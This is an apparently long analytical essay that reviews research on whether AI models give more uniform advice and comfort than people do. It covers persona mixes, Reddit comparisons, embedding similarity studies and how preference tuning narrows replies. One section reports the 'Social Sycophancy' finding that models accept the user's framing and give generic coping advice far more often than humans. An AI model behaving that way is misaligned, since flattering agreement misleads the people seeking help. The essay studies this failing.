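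The human approach also depended heavily on the context. In the domestic violence community, 26% of the top comments took an approach other than Healer. In replies to posters whom "Am I the Asshole?" had found at fault, 93% did. Gemini shifted in the same direction but much less, reaching 26% on those posts. Claude never went above 15.3% in any context, and GPT-5.1 never went above 1.1%.

Much of the variety in the human replies comes from bad advice. Four in ten were Enablers or Doomers, which Kumar and colleagues regard as the failed versions of comfort and challenge. Counting every Enabler as a Healer and every Doomer as a Stoic leaves three approaches. This lowers the effective number of approaches to about 2.2 for humans and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the models, so a clear gap remains even when bad human advice adds nothing to the variety.

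A top-rated comment isn't necessarily good advice, either. People may upvote a comment because it is confident, witty or cruel. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate human replies, it gave a wider range of replies, but experienced advice-givers preferred the original model. A forum's customs also affect how people reply. Commenters on "Am I the Asshole?" are there to deliver a verdict, which encourages bluntness.

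As with the template, the human figures pool many writers, so they don't show that any one adviser adapts to the situation.

### How much depends on the judge

One of the researchers labelled 427 replies by hand to check the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano. The model matched the researcher's first score exactly on 73.1% of replies, but matched the second on only 46.8%. The second scores were within one step of each other on 84.1% of replies, but one step can change the persona, since a soothing reply counts as a Healer at +1 and an Enabler at 0.

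Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the labelling with two other models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. Both labelled far fewer replies as Healers, whether a person or an AI model had written them. The effective number rose to between 4.4 and 4.7 for people and between 1.4 and 3.1 for the AI models that wrote replies.

Combining Stoics and Doomers avoids the unreliable second score. Together they make up all the replies that a judge found hard to hear, so their combined share depends only on the first score, on which the three judges agreed much better.

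| Writer | Healers: GPT-5.4-nano | Healers: Gemma | Healers: Qwen | Hard to hear: GPT-5.4-nano | Hard to hear: Gemma | Hard to hear: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit commenters | 46.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 37.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 75.3% | 1.1% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 4.5% | 27.9% | 23.5% |

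Every model challenged people less than the commenters did, according to all three judges' scores. But "collapse" describes some models better than others. GPT-5.1 almost never gave a reply that was hard to hear, whichever judge did the scoring. Gemma scored more than a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's replies as hard to hear, which is not very far from the human figure of 38%.

Weaker evidence from real-time support suggests the same conclusion. *HEART* (2026) is a benchmark in which people and 16 models continued the same 300 emotional-support conversations. The human replies varied widely in style, while the models' replies tended to follow a consistent template. This is the researchers' interpretation of the replies, which they did not quantify.

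### Leave him, or talk to him?

The case that the models share an approach is therefore fairly strong, at least for those of late 2025, but they could still recommend different things.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) used a word-counting program to compare the top comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice community with four inexpensive models' answers to the same posts. The models were DeepSeek v3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Mistral's Ministral 8B. One of the program's measures, the leave ratio, is higher when a reply contains more language about leaving a relationship and less about staying. It was 0.58 for the commenters and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models.

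One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and possibly couples counselling. The two replies differ in tone, and they also give quite different advice.

On the 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, the top comments had a leave ratio of 0.87, and the models' ratios were between 0.34 and 0.57. Van Nuenen takes the wider gap as a sign that the models hold back however clear the case is. That seems too strong, because he chose these posts for their high share of comments in favour of leaving, which was bound to make the human ratio high. The models' ratios were also 40% to 70% higher than their averages over all the posts, and the human ratio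 was 50% higher. The models therefore responded to the worse situations about as much as people did in proportion, but from a much lower starting level.

Something similar applies to therapeutic language, such as talk of boundaries, healing and self-worth. Van Nuenen found that the models spread it more evenly over topics than the commenters did. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, was 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for the commenters. But the models used two to nearly five times as much of this language, and a higher average lowers the coefficient for the same standard deviation. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the models' use varied at least as much as the commenters' in absolute terms.

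A seeker would notice that models keep using supportive language, even for practical questions. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed dividing it in proportion to income, while a model recommended honouring one's boundaries around financial security and staying open to the partner's perspective.

Van Nuenen chose this community because it is an extreme comparison. Its voting rewards certainty and advice to leave, so a model could have a much lower leave ratio than the community and still give advice like that of most people's friends. The models also differed: DeepSeek's leave ratio was nearly twice GPT-4.1-nano's, and it ended one reply about a demanding boyfriend by telling the woman to run.

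### The same few suggestions

Some kinds of advice do recur across many problems. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took 3,027 personal questions and compared the answers of eight models from 2024 and early 2025 with answers people had given on Reddit and in advice columns. The study mainly measured sycophancy, using a framework called ELEPHANT, but it also looked for recurring suggestions.

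The researchers grouped the most common phrases into four themes: looking after yourself, getting professional help, talking openly, and deep breathing or mindfulness. For each theme, they wrote a list of typical sentences, averaged their embeddings, and measured how close each answer was to that average. On average, the models' answers were closer than the human ones to all four themes.

This result is partly circular. Cheng and colleagues built the themes from common phrases, and the models repeat phrases far more than people do, so the themes were likely to fit the models' answers. Themes drawn only from the human answers might have produced a different result.

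The phrase counts avoid that problem. "Set boundaries" appeared in 20% of the models' answers and "professional help" in 17%. The most common two-word phrase in the human answers was "sounds like", at 5%, which isn't advice. Length probably accounts for some of the difference, because the models often wrote long numbered lists and a longer answer is more likely to contain any given phrase.

The two methods also give different results for which models are most alike. Gemini 1.5 Flash mentioned "professional help" in 45% of its answers, the highest rate for any phrase from any model. Yet its answers were the furthest from the four themes by embedding similarity, perhaps because one line about therapy has little effect on the embedding of a long answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advice was much less formulaic, with "start small" in 6% of answers and "honest conversation" in 5%.

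The same phrase can also stand for different advice. "Setting boundaries" might mean refusing to lend a friend more money, or asking a mother-in-law to phone before she visits.

Two of the ELEPHANT measures come closer to measuring the advice itself. The first, indirect action, covers answers that offer only generic or coping advice, such as journaling, reflecting or seeing a therapist, and leave the person's situation unchanged. This described 53% of the models' answers and 17% of the human ones. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91% of a sample of 150. The second measure is whether an answer accepts the way the person has framed the problem, which the models did 90% of the time and people 60%.

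For example, a longboarder who had fallen badly and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. A human replied that fear is useful and worth listening to. GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and Mistral all offered ways to become more fearless. Their tips may have differed in detail, but none of the four gave the longboarder a reason to question whether becoming fearless was a good idea.

Another questioner, a 20-year-old man, said his three serious relationships had all ended with his partner cheating and asked how to have a successful one. The same four models each gave him a list that included therapy and better communication, and three of the lists also included self-reflection. The human respondent told him that suspicion can't prevent cheating, so he might as well enjoy the relationship he has. Cheng and colleagues picked this case to illustrate indirect action, so it doesn't show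 how often the models' lists overlap this much.

### Longer lists and steadier quality

The verbal harassment study, *Empathy on Demand*, is the main evidence that AI does not simply narrow the range of advice. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand collected 3,652 replies to six abusive comments, three mild and three severe, ranging from "You are a loser" to death threats. The replies came from 604 laypeople imagining they were advising a friend, 216 mental health professionals imagining they were advising a patient, and four AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B).

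The models' replies contained 5.6 ways of coping on average, compared with 1.3 in the human supporters' replies. The models' replies also covered a broader range of strategies overall. About 65% of their suggestions were active, such as reporting the harasser or seeking support from friends, and 35% were forms of avoidance, such as blocking or ignoring the harasser. Active strategies made up 44% of the professionals' suggestions and 26% of the laypeople's.

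With just these two categories, the effective number is about 2.0 for the professionals, 1.9 for the models and 1.8 for the laypeople. The laypeople were the most uniform group by this measure because most of them said some version of "ignore it".

A longer list of suggestions can still make replies more alike. Suppose there are ten sensible ways to respond to an insult. If each human supporter suggests one at random, two seekers will get the same suggestion one time in ten. If a model suggests five at random to each seeker, the two lists will share half their items on average. Each seeker has more to choose from, but the two are also more likely to get some of the same ideas. Bergner and colleagues' percentages count suggestions across all the replies, so they don't measure how much one list overlapped with another.

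All four models wrote in a much more positive tone than either the laypeople or the professionals. A word-counting program, which gives more positive text a higher score, rated the models' emotional tone at 76.7 on average, the laypeople's at 25.6 and the professionals' at 26.7. Training and experience hardly changed how positive a person's reply was.

The models' replies were also more consistent in quality than the human ones. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 7 on how well it took the person's perspective, validated their feelings and encouraged action. The models' scores had standard deviations of 0.35 to 0.45, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for the human scores. Some of this difference is a ceiling effect, since the models averaged 6.8 for encouraging action, which left their scores little room to vary. GPT-4o was also rating its own replies.

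Replies can be consistent in quality without giving the same advice, and that consistency is mostly welcome. The human scores vary so much partly because many of the human replies were poor. If replies become more alike because the worst ones disappear, people seeking comfort are better off.

The study's design limits how far these results generalize. The insults came with almost no context, so supporters had no personal details to respond to, whereas a real friend would know who sent the message and whether it was the first. Participants also had little reason to write at length to an imaginary friend.

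### Matching one suggestion against another

The most direct way to test whether advice is the same would be to extract each recommendation from many replies and count the overlaps. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, did part of this with three small models: Qwen 3 4B, Gemma 4 E4B and MediPhi, a medical model from Microsoft. The models answered 668 posts from mental health communities on Reddit. Another model split each answer into separate recommendations, and a program checked whether each one closely matched one that commenters had made on similar posts.

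About 30% of Qwen's recommendations, 32% of Gemma's and 46% of MediPhi's matched something the commenters had suggested. The commenters either hadn't suggested the rest or had worded them so differently that the program missed the match.

Chandra and colleagues say the models uniformly respond to every kind of problem with self-soothing and reframing, but their figures are more mixed. Suggestions for managing emotions appeared in about 35% of Qwen's answers and at most 55% of Gemma's, so many answers had none. MediPhi comes closer to uniformity, but in a different way. Its answers resembled one another because, whatever the problem, each tended to include at least one suggestion of every kind: something practical, something soothing, a new way to see the situation and someone to turn to.

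The match rates also lack a human baseline. If two groups of commenters made matching recommendations 80% of the time, a 30% match rate for the models would mean their advice was quite different from people's. If the two groups matched only 35% of the time, the models would be nearly as close to the community as its own members are to each other.

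## Do different models give the same answers, and compared with what?

Answers from different AI models resemble one another more than answers from different people do, but the gap is smaller than the best-known study suggests. Someone who switches chatbots will get some variety, though probably less than by asking a second person. Most of the evidence comes from general requests, such as writing slogans or metaphors, so it applies only indirectly to comforting people.

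### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that leave much of the wording to chance. The requests came from a collection of about 26,000, of which 58% asked for creative writing and many of the rest asked for ideas or explanations.

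For each model and request, the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over every pair among the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Answers from two different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues write this range as 71% to 82%, but the percentages don't measure how much content the answers shared.

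Some answers overlapped word for word. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen also gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success, which is less surprising than a match between rival companies' models.

Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity. If the same is true of supportive messages, a man whose oldest friend has stopped replying to him would gain little by asking a second chatbot about it.

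### One river and a long tail

The study's most striking example was the request "Write a metaphor about time". According to the original paper, the answers from all 25 models formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Critics disputed this in a reanalysis published in September 2026. They collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, and Jiang and colleagues gave them 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models. The critics had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and record what each one compared time to, instead of relying on embeddings.

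| | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that use the river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Next most common metaphor | Sculptor, 18.4% | Thief, 4.5% |
| Share that use the weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Number of different metaphors | 37 | 144 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. In both sets, one metaphor dominates and many others are rare, including the weaver. The two clusters had appeared in a plot that reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. When the critics made the same kind of plot from the original answers, it kept only about 18% of the variation.

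Even after this correction, the models' answers don't look very varied. Much of the tail comes from a few models that list several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the new answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river, compared with 92% of the original single-metaphor answers. The effective number of metaphors in these new answers was 1.86, where two equally large clusters would give 2. The tail matters mostly because it shows that the models can produce other metaphors.

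Metaphors about time are also unusually uniform. The critics requested metaphors about 12 topics and measured the share of answers that used the most common idea for each topic. That share was 68% for time, 24% for hope and 23% for nature. Asking for something more original lowered the share across the 12 topics.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the answers, and that embeddings may miss some of the variety in creative writing.

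### How a high score can mislead

The critics also object to the study's baseline, which affects how to read all of its similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of random pairs of answers to different requests, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, whoever writes them.

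A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose several chatbots reply to the man with the silent friend. Any two replies have a similarity of at least 0.72 because both are about his friendship, and two that also make the same suggestion score 1. If 30% of pairs make the same suggestion, the average similarity is 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28, or about 0.80.

Seven in ten pairs of chatbots give the man different suggestions, but their average similarity of 0.80 makes them look almost interchangeable when compared with 0.11 for random pairs. Now suppose he asks his other friends, and 25% of pairs among them agree. Their average similarity would be 0.79, barely below the chatbots'. If no pairs agreed, it would be 0.72. We therefore need the human figure to tell whether the chatbots are unusually uniform.

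The critics used the original study's answers to estimate how similar answers with different ideas really are. They compared pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on the method. The clustering result is partly circular because the program grouped the answers using the same embeddings that the critics then compared, but Claude Fable 5's labels, which were based on reading the text, gave nearly the same median.

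The typical score for different ideas also varied greatly between requests, from 0.26 to 0.90 with the clustering method. A fixed threshold of 0.8 therefore means something different from one request to another.

The lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about what different ideas would score. The highest, 0.82, is well above that level, but much further above the score for random pairs.

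Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method intended to increase variety, and 61% of pairs from the same model still passed 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The critics accept that the convergence is real, though smaller than it first appeared.

Even this remaining effect doesn't show that models are more alike than people. Any group whose members sometimes have the same idea will have more pairs that pass the threshold than a set of pairs chosen because their ideas differ. The 61% was also measured on answers from a single model, so it is weak evidence of what happens when someone switches to another.

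Another of the study's measures compares models directly. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 could come from one model. The critics estimate that if the models were indistinguishable, the figure would be about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, though it isn't clear what a group of 25 people would score.

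Neither side compared the models' answers with human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might have used the same metaphor. The critics tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

### Adding people to the comparison

A month after the reanalysis, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added human answers for comparison. The researchers used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three answers from different volunteers who had contributed to a dataset for training chatbots. They had 23 models answer each request 50 times.

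The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two people, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than the people's. The other eight pairs each included at least one of two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English.

Switching from one model to another lowers the similarity by 0.107, while switching from one model to different people would lower it by 0.200. By this rough estimate, switching models provides a little over half the extra variety that asking different people would.

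The studies all used the same OpenAI program to produce their embeddings, so their scores are roughly comparable, although the requests and models differ.

| Two answers to compare | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 | The reanalysis |
| From different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| From models, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | The reanalysis |
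| From different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| From different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| From the same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The human score is lower than the score for models with different ideas. This may mean models share a style that makes their answers look alike even when their ideas differ. The critics raised this possibility but couldn't test it without human answers.

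The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which may have skewed the human comparison because length can affect similarity scores. When Davey and colleagues shortened the answers to 500 characters, the gap between one model and different people barely changed. But they didn't repeat this check for different models, where the gap is less than half as large. They also tested only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so the results don't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

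The gap also varied by language, and in Basque, people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. The models were less competent in Basque than in most of the other languages, and Davey and colleagues found that the better a model handled a language, the more repetitive its answers were compared with people's.

Results from other tasks are similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers controlled for how the answers were structured. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) is more relevant to comfort because it concerns ratings of emotions. Ratings from pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.47 between models and people. The second figure doesn't measure how much people differ from each other, so it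 can't serve as a human baseline. The better evidence is that people spread their ratings more evenly over the six-point scale than models did.

### What a second chatbot would change

A single similarity score can also miss differences that users notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to judge 90 pairs of answers from the *Artificial Hivemind* data. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with their judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity just 2 out of 5.

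Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models using 25 measures. They put every measure on a common scale:

`N = (random − between) / (random − within)`

Here, "random" is the average distance between randomly paired answers, "between" is the distance between different models' answers to the same request, and "within" is the distance between answers from one model. A score of 1 means switching models adds no variety, and 0 means two models' answers are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the score is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905.

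The score looks close to total agreement partly because the random pairs mostly answer different requests, the same weak baseline as before. If answers with different ideas were 0.30 apart, using that distance instead of the random one would give a score of about 0.62. The raw distances also suggest less agreement, since answers from different models were about 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

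The models differed much more in form than in content. The score was 0.34 for overlap in wording and about 0.1 for the use of stock opening and closing lines. Someone who switches models would probably notice a different manner before different content.

Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026 from five open-weight families. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the distance based on matching sentences rose by 9.6%. On most measures that changed significantly, newer models repeated themselves more and resembled each other less. A user who stays with one model may therefore be losing more variety than before, and switching models may help more.

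Gueorguieva and colleagues counted the tactics in three models' supportive replies. GPT-4o offered facts or pointed to resources in 58% of its replies, Qwen3 in 48% and Llama 3.3 in 20%, so a seeker who moved from Llama to GPT-4o would be almost three times as likely to get information. But all three models paraphrased and validated in nearly every reply, so any of them would almost certainly restate the seeker's problem and call the feeling reasonable.

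Switching models can also affect how blunt the advice is. Among the late-2025 models that Kumar and colleagues compared, Gemini 3 Pro's replies were more likely than GPT-5.1's to include something hard to hear.

### Which people should count as the baseline?

The main objection to *Artificial Hivemind* is that the models' answers may be alike because they share a subject. Studies of comfort that give models and people the same posts avoid this objection. The shared subject makes people's replies more alike too, so it can't explain why the models' replies are more uniform than people's.

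The size of the difference still depends on which people the researchers choose. In the template study, the gap between models and people was much larger for Reddit commenters than for hired writers. The hired writers were also closer to the models than to the Reddit commenters in how often they used each tactic. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 between the hired writers and the three models that answered the same posts, far higher than the correlation between the two human groups.

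By that measure, the models use mostly the same tactics as people with a background in psychology who are paid to comfort a stranger, but the models depart from those tactics less often. The Reddit commenters' frequent personal stories partly reflect the kind of comments a forum attracts and rewards, so they don't represent how people comfort each other in general.

The best comparison is with whoever the seeker would otherwise have asked. If the woman who feels guilty about her father's care home would have written to an online forum for carers, the Reddit figures are the closest guide, and the replies she gets from a chatbot could be much less varied. If she would have gone to a counsellor, the hired writers are probably a better guide, and the loss of variety would be smaller. If she would have told nobody, the chatbot's reply may sound familiar, but it isn't taking the place of a human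 one.

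## Why does training narrow the replies?

Training narrows a model's replies in at least two ways. Preference tuning can make the model almost always give the kind of reply that only a slight majority of raters preferred, and supervised fine-tuning makes it copy any lack of variety in its example replies. In Olmo 3, an open model that two groups of researchers have followed through its training stages, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the replies more than preference tuning did. Outsiders can't repeat that test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini without intermediate versions of the models, so any explanation of those models' comforting replies is partly inference.

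### How a slight majority becomes a habit

From raters' choices between pairs of replies, the developer fits a reward, r(x,y), which scores reply y as an answer to message x. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards depends only on p, the share of raters who prefer the first reply to the second:

`r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = ln(p / (1 − p))`

If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If 60% prefer the first reply, it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

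The developer then trains the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before preference tuning. The aim is to maximise this quantity:

`average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)`

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to message x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the replies that the model in training writes, so it is zero when the models are identical. β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

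Without that penalty, nothing in the objective favours variety. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a model could get the maximum reward by giving the top-scoring reply every time. If several replies tied for the top score, it would lose nothing by always giving the same one.

With the cost included, the best solution is a compromise. Shifting a little probability from one reply to another stops paying off once `r(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))` has the same value for every reply. Solving for π gives:

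`π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z`

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward.

Suppose the reference model replies to the man whose oldest friend has stopped answering his messages by validating his feelings half the time and offering practical help the other half, and 60% of raters prefer the validation. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of validation by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the tuned model validates about 98% of the time. With β = 1, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5, and the model validates 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. The effective number of approaches is 1.09 at β = 0.1 and 1.96 at β = 1.

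In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result that if a share p of raters prefers a reply, its probability in the tuned model is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to between the 10th and 100th power.

The table applies their formula to a reference model that validates half the time.

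| Raters who prefer validation | Tuned model validates, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures count validation as one option, although a model can validate someone in many ways. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same exponential form for whole strategies, along with a minimum share for the strategy with the highest reward. If the reference model validated only 10% of the time and 60% of raters preferred validation, at least 86% of replies would still be validating at β = 0.1.

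Exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. Training that follows the majority filters out these errors, as a vote would. But if some people truly prefer practical help to validation, the same training removes the replies that suit them.

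Slocum and colleagues also argue that tuning would settle on one of two synonyms even when raters have only a slight preference between them. Their formula leaves the reference model's split between the two words unchanged if raters choose each one exactly 50% of the time.

The formula also applies to each message separately. Suppose raters slightly prefer validation for the woman who feels guilty about her father's care home and practical help for the student who has failed his exam. The tuned model would validate her and offer him practical help nearly every time, so the two would still get different kinds of reply from each other. One template would cover everyone only if raters preferred the same kind of reply, even slightly, for almost every message.

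### Is the narrowing a failure of training?

One common explanation is that replies lose variety because of a flaw in how training searches for good answers. The training objective includes a divergence called reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's own replies. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), training with reverse KL settles on one peak of a target distribution that has several, because the penalty for ignoring the others is small. Forward KL instead averages over the target's answers and penalises a model for leaving out any peak.

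GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this picture mainly fits models too simple to match their target. A language model is flexible enough to reproduce several peaks with either version. The difficulty is that the target itself often has only one. They prove this by comparing two replies in the ideal solution:

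`ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β`

If the reference model is equally likely to write both replies, only the second term remains. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward reply more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so in practice the trained model would never write the lower-reward one.

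If both replies earn the same reward, the second term is zero and the tuned model keeps the reference model's ratio, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model reassures people a hundred times for every time it challenges them. If raters like both approaches equally, the ratio will still be a hundred to one after tuning. A rare kind of comfort can become more common relative to the usual kind only if raters prefer it.

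On this account, even a perfectly trained model would give narrow replies, because the objective its developer specified has a narrow solution. More computing power wouldn't help. Raising β would help, but Lanchantin and colleagues note that it also keeps the model closer to a reference that is worse at giving people what they want.

Real training also stops well before the ideal solution, so the formula shows the direction of training but not where a particular model ends up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens during training when a model simply maximises its average reward. A more likely reply comes up more often, gets more reinforcement, and so becomes even more likely.

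In their equation, how fast a reply pulls ahead depends on its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose a model gives one good reply 40% of the time, another good reply 30% and a bad one 30%. If the good replies earn 1 and the bad one earns 0, the average is 0.7 and both good replies have an advantage of 0.3. The products are 0.12 and 0.09, so the more common good reply pulls further ahead of the other, even though raters like them equally.

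The equation does not fully support Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. If every reply earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and training changes nothing. In the example, the drift would fade as the bad reply disappeared.

Training a model on its own newly generated output can add to the feedback. Lanchantin and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, which already chose the name "Astrid" for more than 10% of the random characters they asked it to invent. Preference tuning reduced the variety further, and the loss was greater when the model kept generating new replies to train on than when it learned from a fixed set.

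### The pull of familiar text

GX-Chen and colleagues' result for equal rewards assumes that raters are indifferent when two replies are equally good. They may instead lean towards the one that sounds familiar. Psychologists have found that people come to like what they see often, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tendency typicality bias and add it to the reward:

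`r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α ln π_ref(y|x)`

The first part is how useful the reply really is. The second is how typical it is, which they measure by the probability that a base model gives it, and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. Since exp(α ln π_ref/β) is the same as π_ref^(α/β), putting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

`π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)`

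When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their shares. Suppose α is twice β, so the power is 3, and the reference model reassures the man with the silent friend 50% of the time, suggests a plan 30% of the time and tells a story about a similar friendship 20% of the time. Cubing these shares gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, shows that the tuned model reassures him about 78% of the time, suggests a plan 17% and tells the story 5%. The effective number of approaches falls from 2.8 to 1.9, although no rater thought reassurance would help him more.

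Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each reply's correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same request and had the same correctness score, and checked whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. Their results imply that a reply one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, and about 60% with GLM 4.5.

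That nearly matches the slight majority in the earlier example. At β = 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the more typical reply by 33 to 47.

Two equally correct replies can still differ in quality. The more typical one may also be clearer, better organised or more complete, and a rater who prefers it for those reasons isn't biased. HelpSteer's requests are also general, so its ratings can't show how raters judge comfort.

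The fitted values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in the power either, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, the equivalent α would be 200 times smaller. The power of 3 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* compared five base models with the choices in four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. The test didn't control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

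### Which stage does the narrowing?

The mathematics gives good reason to suspect that preference tuning reduces the diversity of replies. To find out how much of the loss it causes in practice, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared Olmo 3 before and after each stage of post-training. The study used 13 versions of the model, all with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks ranging from maths and summaries to stories and contested questions. Each version answered every request 16 times, and the researchers calculated the average embedding distance between its answers.

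Olmo 3's developers trained three types of model. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and learned this from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. For the RL-Zero models, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or preference tuning.

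| Line | Change after fine-tuning | Change after preference tuning | Change after reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | stage skipped | stage skipped | −7 | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. In both full lines, fine-tuning reduced diversity more than preference tuning and reinforcement learning combined.

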